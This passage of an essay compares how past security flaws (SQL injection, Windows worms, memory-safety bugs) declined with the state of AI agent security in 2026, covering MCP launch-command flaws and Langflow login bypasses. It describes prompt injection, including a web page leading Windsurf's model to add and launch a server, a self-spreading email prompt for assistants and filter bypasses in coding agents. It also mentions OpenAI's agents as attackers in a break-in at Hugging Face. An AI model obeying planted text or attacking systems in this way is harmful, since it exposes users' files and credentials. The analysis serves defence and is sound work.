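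Breaches could explain the same pattern. Grossman wrote in 2007 that SQL injection had been central to some of the largest thefts of credit card data, and that sites with serious flaws would fail the card industry's security standard. Companies that handled card payments therefore had a new reason to remove SQL injection in the years when it fell. XSS usually does less damage, so if these economic incentives drove the decline, XSS should have fallen more slowly.

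WhiteHat's 2015 report includes a survey of 118 customers that gives some direct evidence about outside pressure. Organisations that fixed flaws mainly to comply with rules repaired 86% of those they found, while organisations that mainly wanted to reduce risk repaired 18%. The compliance-driven group also had about half as many flaws per site. WhiteHat suspects that some of that group looked only for the flaws the rules covered, which would make both of its figures look better than they are.

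Exposure to attackers had a less consistent effect. In 2007 Grossman found that retail sites were more secure than sites in other industries, and suggested that constant attacks had forced retailers to fix their flaws. By 2014, 55% of retail sites had a serious flaw open every day of the year, compared with 35% of sites in finance and insurance. The two reports used different measures, but many retail sites were still insecure after seven more years of attacks.

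Part of the fall on live sites could have come from programmers who made the same mistakes as before but corrected them after testing. Veracode's first scans of new applications kept finding SQL injection at about the same rate, but roughly 40% of the individual flaws were gone by the third scan. Gibson points out that WhiteHat's figures may include sites whose owners had already repaired them after earlier tests. Gibson also suggests that protective software in front of the sites, or a move to databases that don't use SQL, may have contributed.

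In Veracode's 2022 figures, SQL injection appeared in 11.8% of .NET applications, half the overall rate of 23.5%, although .NET programmers had seen the same breaches as everyone else. This is weak evidence that tools reduced SQL injection, because .NET applications may also differ in purpose or in who writes them. Google's internal results are better evidence, because XSS became rare there after the company blocked the unsafe functions.

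David C says a decade of compromises and leaks led people to build better defaults into their tools, which made SQL injection rare because programmers no longer had to be careful every time. This explanation is probably right about XSS, since frameworks added automatic escaping specifically for security. It fits SQL injection less well, because programmers adopted object-relational mappers largely to save work and got the protection as a side effect. This may be why SQL injection declined first.

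Many agent tools don't get that protection. An MCP server that lets a model query a database often has to handle SQL directly, because a mapper's ready-made lookups are too narrow. In WhiteHat Security's *Web Applications Security Statistics Report* (2016), SQL injection was the least common of 15 types of flaw on websites. Among the flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed in MCP servers, it was the most common. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because the first is by share of sites and the second by share of flaws. But we would expect this contrast if frameworks had made SQL injection rare on websites, rather than better-informed programmers, whom many people credited. Someone who has built websites with a mapper for ten years may never have had to write a safe query by hand.

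## What ended the Windows worms and reduced memory-safety bugs

SQL injection became rarer while expensive breaches and safer frameworks were both spreading, so it is hard to separate their effects. Microsoft made Windows safer after a series of worms (programs that copy themselves across a network), while Google reduced memory-safety bugs in Android without a comparable disaster. Comparing these two cases helps show whether reform needs a disaster, a company that controls the platform, or a safe option that takes less work than the unsafe one.

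### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm exploited a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses and sent the worm to any vulnerable server it found. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The worm also infected Microsoft's own site for distributing Windows updates. Researchers had discovered the flaw a month earlier, but the owners of the infected machines had not patched IIS.

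Code Red did little direct damage, partly because its author designed the attack badly. The worm was supposed to flood the White House website with traffic, but it targeted a fixed IP address, which made the attack easy to deflect. Even so, *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) put the cost of the worm and its later variants at more than $2.6 billion.

Slammer followed on 25 January 2003, exploiting a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), it infected at least 75,000 machines, and its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or about ten hours at Code Red's rate and just over two minutes at Slammer's. Slammer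 soon slowed because it clogged the networks it was using, and it took about ten minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. That eased the congestion, but the worm spread so fast that only defences already in place could protect vulnerable machines. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, but it helped only the customers who had installed it.

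### Microsoft's response

In *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), Microsoft security engineer Michael Howard describes the company's change of direction. Before the worms, a small security team helped product teams one at a time, which Howard says "simply wasn't scalable." After Code Red and Nimda, another 2001 worm, some customers reconsidered using IIS, and Microsoft's compiler team began considering defences that a compiler could add automatically. That autumn the company paused work on its .NET software so engineers could take security training and look for more bugs.

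On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft staff a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The Register (2002) published the memo with a sceptical introduction, noting that Microsoft had stopped its email program from launching malicious files automatically only after years of public humiliation.

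Microsoft then halted development of its next server version of Windows and of two service packs (large collections of updates) while developers searched the code for flaws. The halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks, according to *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002). Thurrott traces the whole initiative to an executive's reaction to an embarrassing flaw in Windows XP's Universal Plug and Play feature, whereas Howard gives more weight to the worms. Even if Thurrott is right, the flaw would probably have been less embarrassing if Code Red had not come a few months earlier.

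None of this protected software that customers had already installed, as Slammer showed a year later. In August 2003, the Blaster worm exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched less than a month before. Windows XP included a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from the network, but it was off by default. Within days, Microsoft decided to turn it on by default in new copies, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

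Existing users got the new default a year later, in Windows XP Service Pack 2. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) says the update enabled the firewall "in almost all configurations". According to Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP*, recent worms made the update a top priority, and the company moved many of its best programmers from other projects to work on it.

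Three years passed between Code Red and Service Pack 2, and the Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser worms all spread in that time. Microsoft controlled the operating system and had already written a firewall for it, but the company turned the firewall on by default only after several outbreaks.

### Fewer flaws or fewer infections

Large network worms became rare after Sasser in spring 2004, with exceptions such as Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017. The flaws that such worms need continued to appear. Naraine (2005) reported in *Sasser* that Microsoft issued 32 critical bulletins in the year after the worm for flaws that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user.

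The firewall probably explains much of the difference, but some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that by late 2005 Microsoft's removal tool was deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, almost none of them from machines with Service Pack 2. But Service Pack 2 also patched the flaw that Blaster used, so those machines would have been safe from it even with the firewall off.

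A flaw from August 2006 provides a better test, because Service Pack 2 had no patch for it. Attackers could use it to run their own code over a network, as Blaster and Sasser had done with earlier flaws. A worm appeared but hardly spread. Seltzer (2006), in *The End of the Worm Era*, credits the firewall, which in its default configuration would have stopped almost any attack of this kind. Cheap home routers also helped, because they don't normally pass on the connections that most worms relied on.

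Attackers' motives may also have changed. Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye told Naraine that a big worm is bad for criminals because it alerts people and prompts them to install patches. He added that there had been only about five major worms in five years, so a single quiet year meant little. If worms arrived at random about once a year, a year with none would have a 37% chance. By the time Seltzer wrote, the gap had lasted about 2.3 years, which would have about a 10% chance. Something had probably changed by then, but the calculation can't show whether it was the defences or the attackers.

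Microsoft also reported a drop in serious flaws, from 40 critical or important security bulletins in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server to 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process behind the newer product. Teams worked out how an attacker might misuse each component, scanned the code automatically, and submitted the product to a separate security team before release. Lipner and Howard worked at Microsoft and had helped build this process, but they still said it was too early to make conclusive claims for the process.

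The count may have fallen from 40 to 9 partly because some of the remaining flaws were in services that were disabled by default. Howard (2003) explains in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* that Microsoft turned off less commonly used services, including IIS, which made any flaws in them much harder to exploit. Microsoft's severity ratings take default settings into account, so a flaw in a disabled service could receive a lower rating and drop out of the count. In its first two years, the new version of IIS needed one security bulletin, for a component that Windows did not install by default.

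Microsoft's programme also included annual security training, because Lipner and Howard found that few new graduates knew about problems such as buffer overflows. If ignorance was a major cause of the flaws, the training should have helped. But Microsoft introduced it together with scanners, reviews and safer defaults, so the programme's results cannot show how much the training contributed.

### Memory-safety bugs before Rust

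Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all exploited buffer overflows, which were an old problem even then. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) dates the first report of memory-safety flaws to 1972. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected roughly 10% of computers on the internet within 24 hours. *The rise of Moltbook* (Edwards, 2026) notes that the worm used flaws that administrators knew about but had not bothered to patch. The US government responded by funding CERT, but programmers went on writing operating systems in C.

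For decades the software industry mostly tried to limit the harm from memory-safety bugs rather than prevent them. Google (2024) describes three successive approaches: patching reported flaws, making the remaining flaws harder to exploit, and searching for flaws before attackers found them.

The stack canary is an example of making flaws harder to exploit. When a function finishes, the program jumps back to an address stored in memory, and an attacker who overflows a nearby buffer can replace that address. The compiler puts a secret value between the buffer and the address. An overflow that reaches the address normally overwrites the secret value too, and the program stops if that value has changed. A programmer can add this protection with a compiler setting. However, the bug remains, and attackers can get around the protection if they learn the secret value or overwrite some other part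 of memory.

Google and other companies also used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot show that none are left. Google found that teams needed constant pressure to run the tests and fix the bugs.

After all this work, and more than thirty years after the Morris worm, memory-safety bugs still made up about 70% of the severe flaws in code written in memory-unsafe languages, according to Google's figures in ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach*. A share doesn't measure whether the number of these bugs rose or fell.

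For most of that time, there was no good substitute for C and C++. Java was safe but did not allow the direct control over memory that the core of an operating system needs. Rust, which offers both safety and control, was not ready until 2015. Microsoft could respond to Blaster by changing a default, but in 2003 it had few practical ways to stop writing Windows in C and C++.

### Android's new code

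Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. It attributes the decision to the growing cost and complexity of managing memory-safety bugs and does not mention a particular attack. In 2015, researchers had shown that a single message could exploit a group of Android flaws called Stagefright and take over a phone. Incidents like that probably added to the cost, but Android never had an outbreak like Code Red.

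Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, which Google estimated from the 27 in the first nine months. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, then below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

These figures also help to rule out a general drop in scrutiny as the reason memory-safety flaws declined. If the counts and the shares cover the same reports, Android's flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, when a general drop in scrutiny should have reduced them too.

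Google achieved this while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place. That was possible because flaws in existing code become rarer as people find and fix them. In Google's model, the density of flaws falls exponentially with the age of the code:

density after *t* years = starting density × e^(−*t*/λ)

Google found that new code in Android and the Chromium browser had about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, which implies an average flaw lifetime, λ, of 2.5 years. Figures from a broader study of open-source software put the ratio at 3.4, which implies an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

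The table applies both rates to an invented program that contains 1,000 hidden flaws on the day its programmers stop adding new ones.

| Years later | Flaws left, 2.5-year lifetime | Flaws left, 4.1-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 449 | 613 |
| 5 | 135 | 294 |
| 10 | 18 | 87 |

Large projects can't switch languages all at once, so Google simulated a gradual change. The simulated codebase doubled every six years, and its programmers took ten years to move new work to safe languages. The number of memory-safety flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because most of that code was old by then.

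Flaws decline as code ages only if someone finds and fixes them, so an abandoned MCP server does not benefit. Maintained agent products consist mostly of new code, which contains the most flaws according to Google's model. Safer functions are also easiest to adopt at this stage, because there is little old code to convert.

### One near-miss in five million lines

By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in it. This was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 flaws per million lines, which would be about 5,000 flaws in the same amount of code.

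Rates of 1,000 flaws per million lines for C and C++ and 0.2 for Rust imply a 5,000-fold reduction, but Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x". That caution is sensible because an estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur at random, finding one is consistent with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 in that much code. At the upper end, Rust would have 1.1 flaws per million lines, about 900 times fewer than C and C++.

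Rust code in Android is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If flaws last 2.5 years on average before being found, people would have found about 55% of those in two-year-old code. Including the undiscovered flaws would roughly double the estimate for Rust, which hardly matters when the gap is this large.

Differences in how people wrote the code are harder to account for. The C and C++ figure is historical, and Vander Stoep does not explain how Google calculated it. Some of the older code predates modern testing tools, and Google may have used Rust for different kinds of work. Comparing new Rust with new C++ by the same programmers would be fairer and might shrink the gap considerably, though better testing alone probably doesn't explain most of a thousandfold difference.

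About 4% of Android's Rust is in blocks marked `unsafe`, which allow operations that the compiler does not check. Those roughly 200,000 lines would contain about 200 flaws at the historical C and C++ rate. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe Rust has fewer flaws than that rate predicts because the blocks disable only some of the checks and reviewers examine them more closely. Programmers also wrap the blocks in safe abstractions, as Kern recommends.

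The older defences were still useful. Android's memory allocator surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may write to. Because of these pages, the overflow in CrabbyAVIF caused a crash that an attacker could not have used to take control of the phone.

Rust also saved work. Google reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. The programmers were mostly Google engineers, and many wrote both languages. But nobody assigned the tasks at random, and C++ changes may more often involve old code that is hard to modify. The figures also leave out the work of learning Rust and connecting it to existing C++ code. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to work on connecting the two languages.

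Vander Stoep calls the effect on productivity the biggest surprise, so Google cannot have chosen Rust for these savings. They may still persuade other companies to follow. A company that bears little of the harm from its products' flaws has little reason to pay for security, but it will adopt a safer tool that saves its programmers time. Object-relational mappers probably spread for much the same reason.

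### Attacks on agents by December 2026

Attackers are already targeting agent software. The security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded attempts to steal credentials, run commands and mine cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). The targets included MCP servers and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different language models. Decoys show that attackers are looking for such systems, but not how many real ones they have broken into.

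Worms have reached developers' AI tools too. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in the npm package registry that steals developers' keys and uses a fake MCP server to spread through AI coding assistants. Another worm, Miasma, put commands into the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and several other development tools. SafeDep warns in *Config Files That Run Code* that a developer could trigger such commands just by opening a downloaded project.

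In September 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four major coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents were supposed to install only a specific, reviewed version of each plugin. They requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could exploit this to run code without the user clicking on anything. One mistake could therefore expose users of several products at once, though the disclosure itself is not evidence of an outbreak.

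None of these incidents is known to have approached the scale or disruption of Code Red. In August 2026, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* still described "the first big AI hack" as a future event. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer was serious, but OpenAI's agents were the attackers, and no one had hijacked them. The public record of attacks is also incomplete, because a worm that quietly steals keys is much harder to count than one that floods networks.

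### Whether a disaster has to come first

Crosley predicts that agents will have their "Code Red moment" before their makers develop a security culture. This could be a prompt injection that copies itself from agent to agent through shared MCP servers, or a mass theft of credentials through one popular connector. Crosley expects makers to adopt secure defaults only afterwards, because that is what happened on the early web.

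Miessler describes one way an outbreak could start. An attacker collects email addresses, waits until enough of their owners have agents reading their mail, and then sends one message that could reach all those agents at about the same time. In 2024, researchers built a small version, a prompt that made test email assistants pass it on to other assistants. A real outbreak would also need many assistants that obey the same message and can send mail without approval.

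Microsoft's history supports Crosley's prediction. After Code Red, Moore and Shannon complained that it "seems to take a global, catastrophic incident" to make people respond to a known threat. Microsoft changed the firewall default within days of Blaster, although it had written the firewall years before. The worms also gave customers a reason to consider other products, so Microsoft's flaws began to do more harm to its own business.

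Other changes fit the prediction less well.

| Change | Earlier disaster | Who could impose it | Practical safe option | Effect on the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the Morris worm, from 1988 | One worm | Nobody | Hardly any for low-level code | Memory-safety bugs remained common |
| Windows firewall on by default, 2004 | Several worms | Microsoft | Firewall already in Windows | Flaws continued, but worms found it harder to reach them |
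| Libraries that write SQL, 2000s | Some large thefts | Nobody | Libraries that also saved work | SQL injection became less common |
| Memory-safe languages in Android, from 2019 | No single one | Google | Rust, among others | Memory-safety bugs fell sharply |

Four cases chosen with hindsight cannot establish a rule, but they count against the idea that a disaster is necessary or sufficient for improvement. The flaws themselves declined in the two cases where programmers got a practical replacement for the risky operation. Controlling the platform let Microsoft and Google make changes that no individual programmer could have made, but it was not essential, since SQL libraries spread without it.

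Agent software has its own small counterexample to Crosley's prediction. The maintainers of the MCP kit for TypeScript turned on protection against DNS rebinding after a vulnerability report, with no known mass attack to force them. However, this was one setting in one kit, and it took effect only for servers that developers created in a particular way.

A disaster may also lead makers to fix only what the attackers used. SANDWORM_MODE spread through a fake MCP server and Miasma through configuration files. If either had become as large as Code Red, makers might have restricted which servers and files an agent trusts but left SQL injections and path traversals in the genuine servers. Microsoft's firewall similarly kept attackers away from flaws that remained in Windows.

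The visible disaster may never come, either. Maiffret's point about criminals in 2005 applies at least as well to agents, which hold passwords and keys that are worth more to a thief if nobody notices the theft. Makers could then face years of small thefts that they can't easily trace to a particular product, which would give them much less reason to change than Blaster gave Microsoft.

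## What agent makers do once a flaw is reported

Once a researcher reports a flaw, the agent's maker can no longer claim not to know about it. The maker can fix only the one place where the researcher found it, or change the library, protocol or default that made the mistake easy.

Fixing a flaw in one place often leaves it open in another. In December 2025, Anthropic fixed the check meant to confine its Git server to one repository. Rulestack's *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (2026) reports that another way around the same limit worked until version 2026.10.28. Git lets a small file named `.git` point to a repository stored elsewhere, so a folder inside the permitted area can open a repository outside it.

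### Starting whatever the configuration names

The biggest argument about where to repair agent software concerns the way MCP starts local servers. A client that uses the STDIO transport has to know which program to launch. In the official Python kit, a programmer supplies the program and its arguments:

```
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
```

The kit runs `myapp.py` with Python and then tries to exchange MCP messages with it. It does not first check that the command names an MCP server, which would be difficult because the usual way to check is to start the program and wait for an answer. If the command is `rm` and the arguments tell it to delete every file, the operating system deletes the files, and the kit then reports that it could not connect.

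This is harmless while the programmer writes both values, but products became exploitable when they let other people supply the values. The security company OX Security first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research program whose users could add their own MCP servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers first blamed an adapter made by LangChain, a company whose software many agents use, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code underneath.

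OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports more than 30 disclosures to makers and at least ten CVEs rated high or critical. The products let outsiders reach the launch command in different ways:

- Langflow, a tool for building agents, had a settings page that accepted launch commands. Anyone who opened the page received a session token, so an attacker needed no account. OX Security found 915 Langflow servers on the public internet.
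- Letta, an online service for building agents, offered its customers only network connections to MCP servers. The software behind the page also accepted STDIO. The researchers altered a "test connection" request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production servers.
- Windsurf, an AI code editor, kept its list of MCP servers in a file that the AI could edit. A hostile web page persuaded the model to add a server, and Windsurf launched it without any further action by the user.
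- Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One permitted program was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages but also has an option, `-c`, that runs any command.

The company also got a harmless trial version of a malicious server into 9 of 11 MCP registries. This is a different problem, because a user who installs such a server has chosen to run it, and no check on the launch command would help unless someone had inspected the server first.

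OX Security's headline figures are 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. Neither figure measures how many products let an outsider choose a launch command. Most programs that include the kit may never allow this, and an MCP server that launches no other servers cannot have this flaw. The disclosures and the commands that ran on six companies' live services are much better evidence.

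### Whose job it is to check

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the official kits to protect everyone who used them. Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said developers were responsible for cleaning the input. LangChain also called it expected behaviour.

In the one sentence of its reply that ITPro quotes, Anthropic did not accept that this was a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That is a reasonable answer for a coding assistant that shows its user an edit to the configuration file and waits for approval. It does not apply to Langflow, where a stranger could send a request that nobody had to approve. It may not even apply to Windsurf, which, according to OX Security, changed the file without showing the user what would change.

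*Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), US government guidance from CISA and the FBI, helps to separate these cases. It calls it dangerous to put a user's input directly into an operating system command, but makes an exception where "software intentionally allows users to execute commands", and gives a terminal program as an example. The guidance is voluntary and addresses software for critical infrastructure, but the distinction applies elsewhere too. In MCP, whether running a command is a flaw or an intended feature depends on who chooses the command.

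| Who chooses the launch command | Example | Does the exception fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer, in the source code | The kit's intended use | No exception needed, as there is no outside input |
| The computer's owner | Settings in a desktop assistant | Yes, as with a terminal |
| A customer of an online service | Letta | No, since Letta's page did not offer it |
| A stranger | Langflow with its default settings | No |
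| A model that has read hostile text | Windsurf | No, since the user did not choose the command |

Anthropic's case is therefore good for the kit but poor for the products built on it. CISA's suggested repairs support this conclusion, because none of them suits a launcher. The kit already keeps the command separate from its arguments, but that does not help when the attacker picks the command. A built-in function cannot replace the command when the purpose is to start another program. Allowing only letters, digits and underscores would have stopped the `npx` trick, but it would also reject `myapp.py`.

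Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team publishes an MCP server, reaches a similar conclusion in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, noting that the affected products are all programs that launch servers. In this reading, the flaw is that those programs trust configuration from marketplaces, shared project files or a model's suggestions. The kit relies on the programs to check that configuration, so the advisory goes too far in placing the flaw at "the core of MCP".

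Smimite also makes a weaker supporting point, that Anthropic's Python kit is absent from the list of affected products. Smimite names the part of the kit that developers use to write servers, but OX Security's complaint is about `StdioServerParameters`, which belongs to the part for writing clients. In Langflow, for example, OX Security traced a user's configuration through one of Langflow's own files into that function and then to the operating system.

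Smimite is right about where the bug is, but the fix doesn't have to go there. An SQL injection is also a bug in the program that builds the query, yet Google got rid of it by changing the query function.

### Would a safer launcher have worked?

OX Security suggested two changes. In the first, developers would list complete launch commands in advance, and users could only choose from the list. In the second, a developer who wanted to allow arbitrary commands would have to say so:

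```
StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["myapp.py"],
    allow_unsafe_command_execution=True
)
```

A list of permitted commands would have protected Letta and Langflow if it had fixed the arguments as well as the program. Flowise shows that restricting the program alone is not enough. Python has a `-c` option that runs whatever code follows it, and a launcher that refused to start Python would be useless to a large share of MCP developers. OX Security's table also includes Upsonic, whose list of permitted commands failed in the same way. Yet OX Security's summary suggests "a command allowlist" as something Anthropic could add, but does not mention that the list would have to cover arguments.

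A fixed list would not suit a desktop assistant, whose users expect to add any server they like. Its makers, like those of most products in the dispute, would have to set the flag. The kit cannot determine whether text came from the computer's owner or a stranger, because that depends on how the product handles logins and who can edit its files.

The flag would still have had some value because, like Rust's `unsafe` blocks, it would have shown reviewers where to look. A Langflow programmer would have had to type "unsafe" next to a value that came from a web page, which might have prompted someone to ask who could send that value. A security team could also have searched all its code for the flag. But every existing program would have stopped working until someone added a line.

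Leaving each product's maker to fix the flaw was slow. When OX Security published its findings, it listed three of the ten products as patched, one as carrying a warning, and six only as "reported". Some of those six may have been patched since. OX Security reported the flaw to Langflow's maintainers on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March, 66 days later.

According to ITPro, Anthropic did update its security policy to say that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution and are responsible for securing their own code. Careless developers probably won't read this, so it mostly informs those who are already careful. The protocol's July 2026 revision still has the client launch the server as a subprocess.

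Anthropic may also no longer be the only party that could make the change. Tom's Hardware notes that it gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX Security contacted Langflow. Anthropic did not rely on this transfer in the quoted part of its reply.

### Langflow's login default

Langflow's makers, unlike Anthropic, accepted that it had flaws and repeatedly tried to fix them. IBM owns the project and publishes its security bulletins. Users can write Python code for Langflow to run. In CISA's terms, it intentionally lets users execute commands, so its security depends almost entirely on who counts as a user.

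Until version 1.13.0, Langflow had a setting called `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` on by default, which logged in anyone who could reach the server as a superuser, an account with full control. This is convenient on a programmer's own laptop. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes the source code's warning that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", so whoever wrote the warning understood the danger.

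The default undid an earlier repair. In 2025, attackers had exploited CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the function that checks a user's Python code for errors. The function ran parts of the code it was checking and did not require a login. Python can run code as soon as a program defines a function, before anybody calls it:

```
def harmless(x=delete_everything()):
    return x
```

Python has to run `delete_everything()` immediately to find the default value of `x`. The fix for the 2025 flaw required a login to use the checking function. But with automatic login on, an attacker could get a superuser token from one address and use it to call the checking function at another. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-9198. In August, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using, which by then included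 five other Langflow flaws.

IBM then repaired access to Langflow three times in under four months.

| IBM's bulletin | What an outsider could do | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | Get a superuser token valid for 365 days | 1.10.1 |
| 21 August 2026 | Use some MCP connections as the superuser without a key | 1.11.2 |
| 28 October 2026 | Still start a superuser session | 1.13.0 |

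The first row comes from IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026). Langflow's settings also allowed other websites to make requests with a visitor's credentials, so a malicious page could have stolen a token from a visitor with access to a private Langflow server.

IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* describes a flaw that remained after an incomplete fix. Langflow required a key only for the login modes on a list, and the list left out the default mode, "none". When a particular MCP feature was on, Langflow treated callers without a key as the superuser.

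The October flaw, CVE-2026-93680, also came from an incomplete fix. IBM's bulletin, as quoted by The Hacker News, refers to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". According to *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026), the earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous visitors start a session. A shorter life limits the damage from a stolen token but does little against someone who can request a new one at any time.

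With a superuser session, an attacker could reach Langflow's MCP tools, create a workflow containing Python code, and have the server run it. IBM gave this second step a separate identifier, CVE-2026-110186, and rated both flaws 9.8 out of 10. Every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 had them, so customers who followed IBM's July advice to install 1.10.1 were still exposed. A complete fix arrived only on 22 October, 112 days after the first bulletin.

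Langflow version 1.13.0 finally turned automatic login off by default. This is the closest Langflow has come to a structural fix, because a new server now requires a login even if its owner doesn't know the setting exists. But automatic login may not have been the whole problem. The Hacker News notes that IBM's bulletin leaves open whether servers that already had it turned off were vulnerable.

The most likely reason for the delay is the effect on existing users. People who had never needed a password had to prepare an account for password login before upgrading, or they could lock themselves out. Langflow's documentation warns that users who reinstall the program to get back in may permanently lose their work. IBM released version 1.12.8, which left the old default on, the same day as 1.13.0, perhaps for people who were not ready to change. PHP's developers had faced the same problem with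 `register_globals`.

### Protected on one route and open on another

Many of Langflow's other flaws came from existing protections that did not cover every route an attacker could use. This was true of four of the five flaws in the August bulletin. In one, the login list left out its default mode. In another, Langflow confined file access to a permitted folder, but an attacker could put `../` in an unchecked part of the path. Old addresses for running workflows still worked without the ownership check that Langflow's programmers had added to the new ones. One way of connecting to a language model skipped the existing guard against server-side request forgery.

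The launch command has the same history. By mid-2026 Langflow was checking MCP configurations that arrived through its MCP settings before using them, but not those uploaded as files, according to IBM's *MCP Server Configuration Validator Bypass via File Upload API*. An attacker with an account could therefore upload a configuration that would have been rejected if it had arrived through the settings.

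Langflow also tried to block dangerous environment variables, the settings a program inherits when it starts. Some of them make a command interpreter run extra code even if the launch command is harmless. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) records that the list of forbidden variables was incomplete, so an attacker without an account could run code on the server. The list was in the same file that OX Security had identified in April as passing a user's configuration to the MCP kit. Langflow's programmers had therefore done what Anthropic said developers should do, but their check missed some variables. Filters on the commands an agent may run fail in much the same way. Adversa AI found that attackers could get past them in 10 of 11 popular open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

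Older repairs also needed further work. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a path traversal in the part of Langflow that serves profile pictures, which an outsider could use to read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. Version 1.7.1 fixed it, and version 1.9.0 strengthened the same code in April 2026. In the last two weeks of August, CrowdSec saw attempts at the original attack from 275 IP addresses, presumably because some servers were still running an older version.

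Christey had seen the same pattern of narrow patches in other young products. A safe abstraction would have made every route use the same check, and one recent repair goes some way towards this. Version 1.13.0 could confuse a user's storage with a workflow's, so one user might read or change another's data. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, a later release keeps the two kinds of storage apart, which prevents the confusion on every route.

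Langflow probably isn't unusually careless. Attackers and researchers examine it closely, and IBM publishes what they find, including failures of its own fixes. On 29 October it released CVE records for 29 other Langflow flaws. A maker that fixes flaws silently would look better in the record, but its users would be worse off because they have less reason to install an update if they don't know it fixes a critical flaw. In October, the security company Pillar Security accused the makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, of silently fixing a flaw that let attackers run code (Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). CISA's guidance lists failing to issue CVEs promptly for critical flaws as a bad practice.

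The same pattern appears across organizations. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who says that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same request forgery flaw in their MCP servers. Each fix protects only one server, so the next programmer who writes a tool that fetches a web address will have to think of the attack independently, unless a shared library refuses internal addresses by default.

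### Four revisions of the login rules

MCP's designers did change the standard itself in one area, authorisation, which decides who may use a server and what they may do there. The protocol launched in November 2024 without any authorisation rules, so each server's developer had to invent a method or go without. The designers have since revised the rules four times (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

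| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A common framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tokens name the server they are for |
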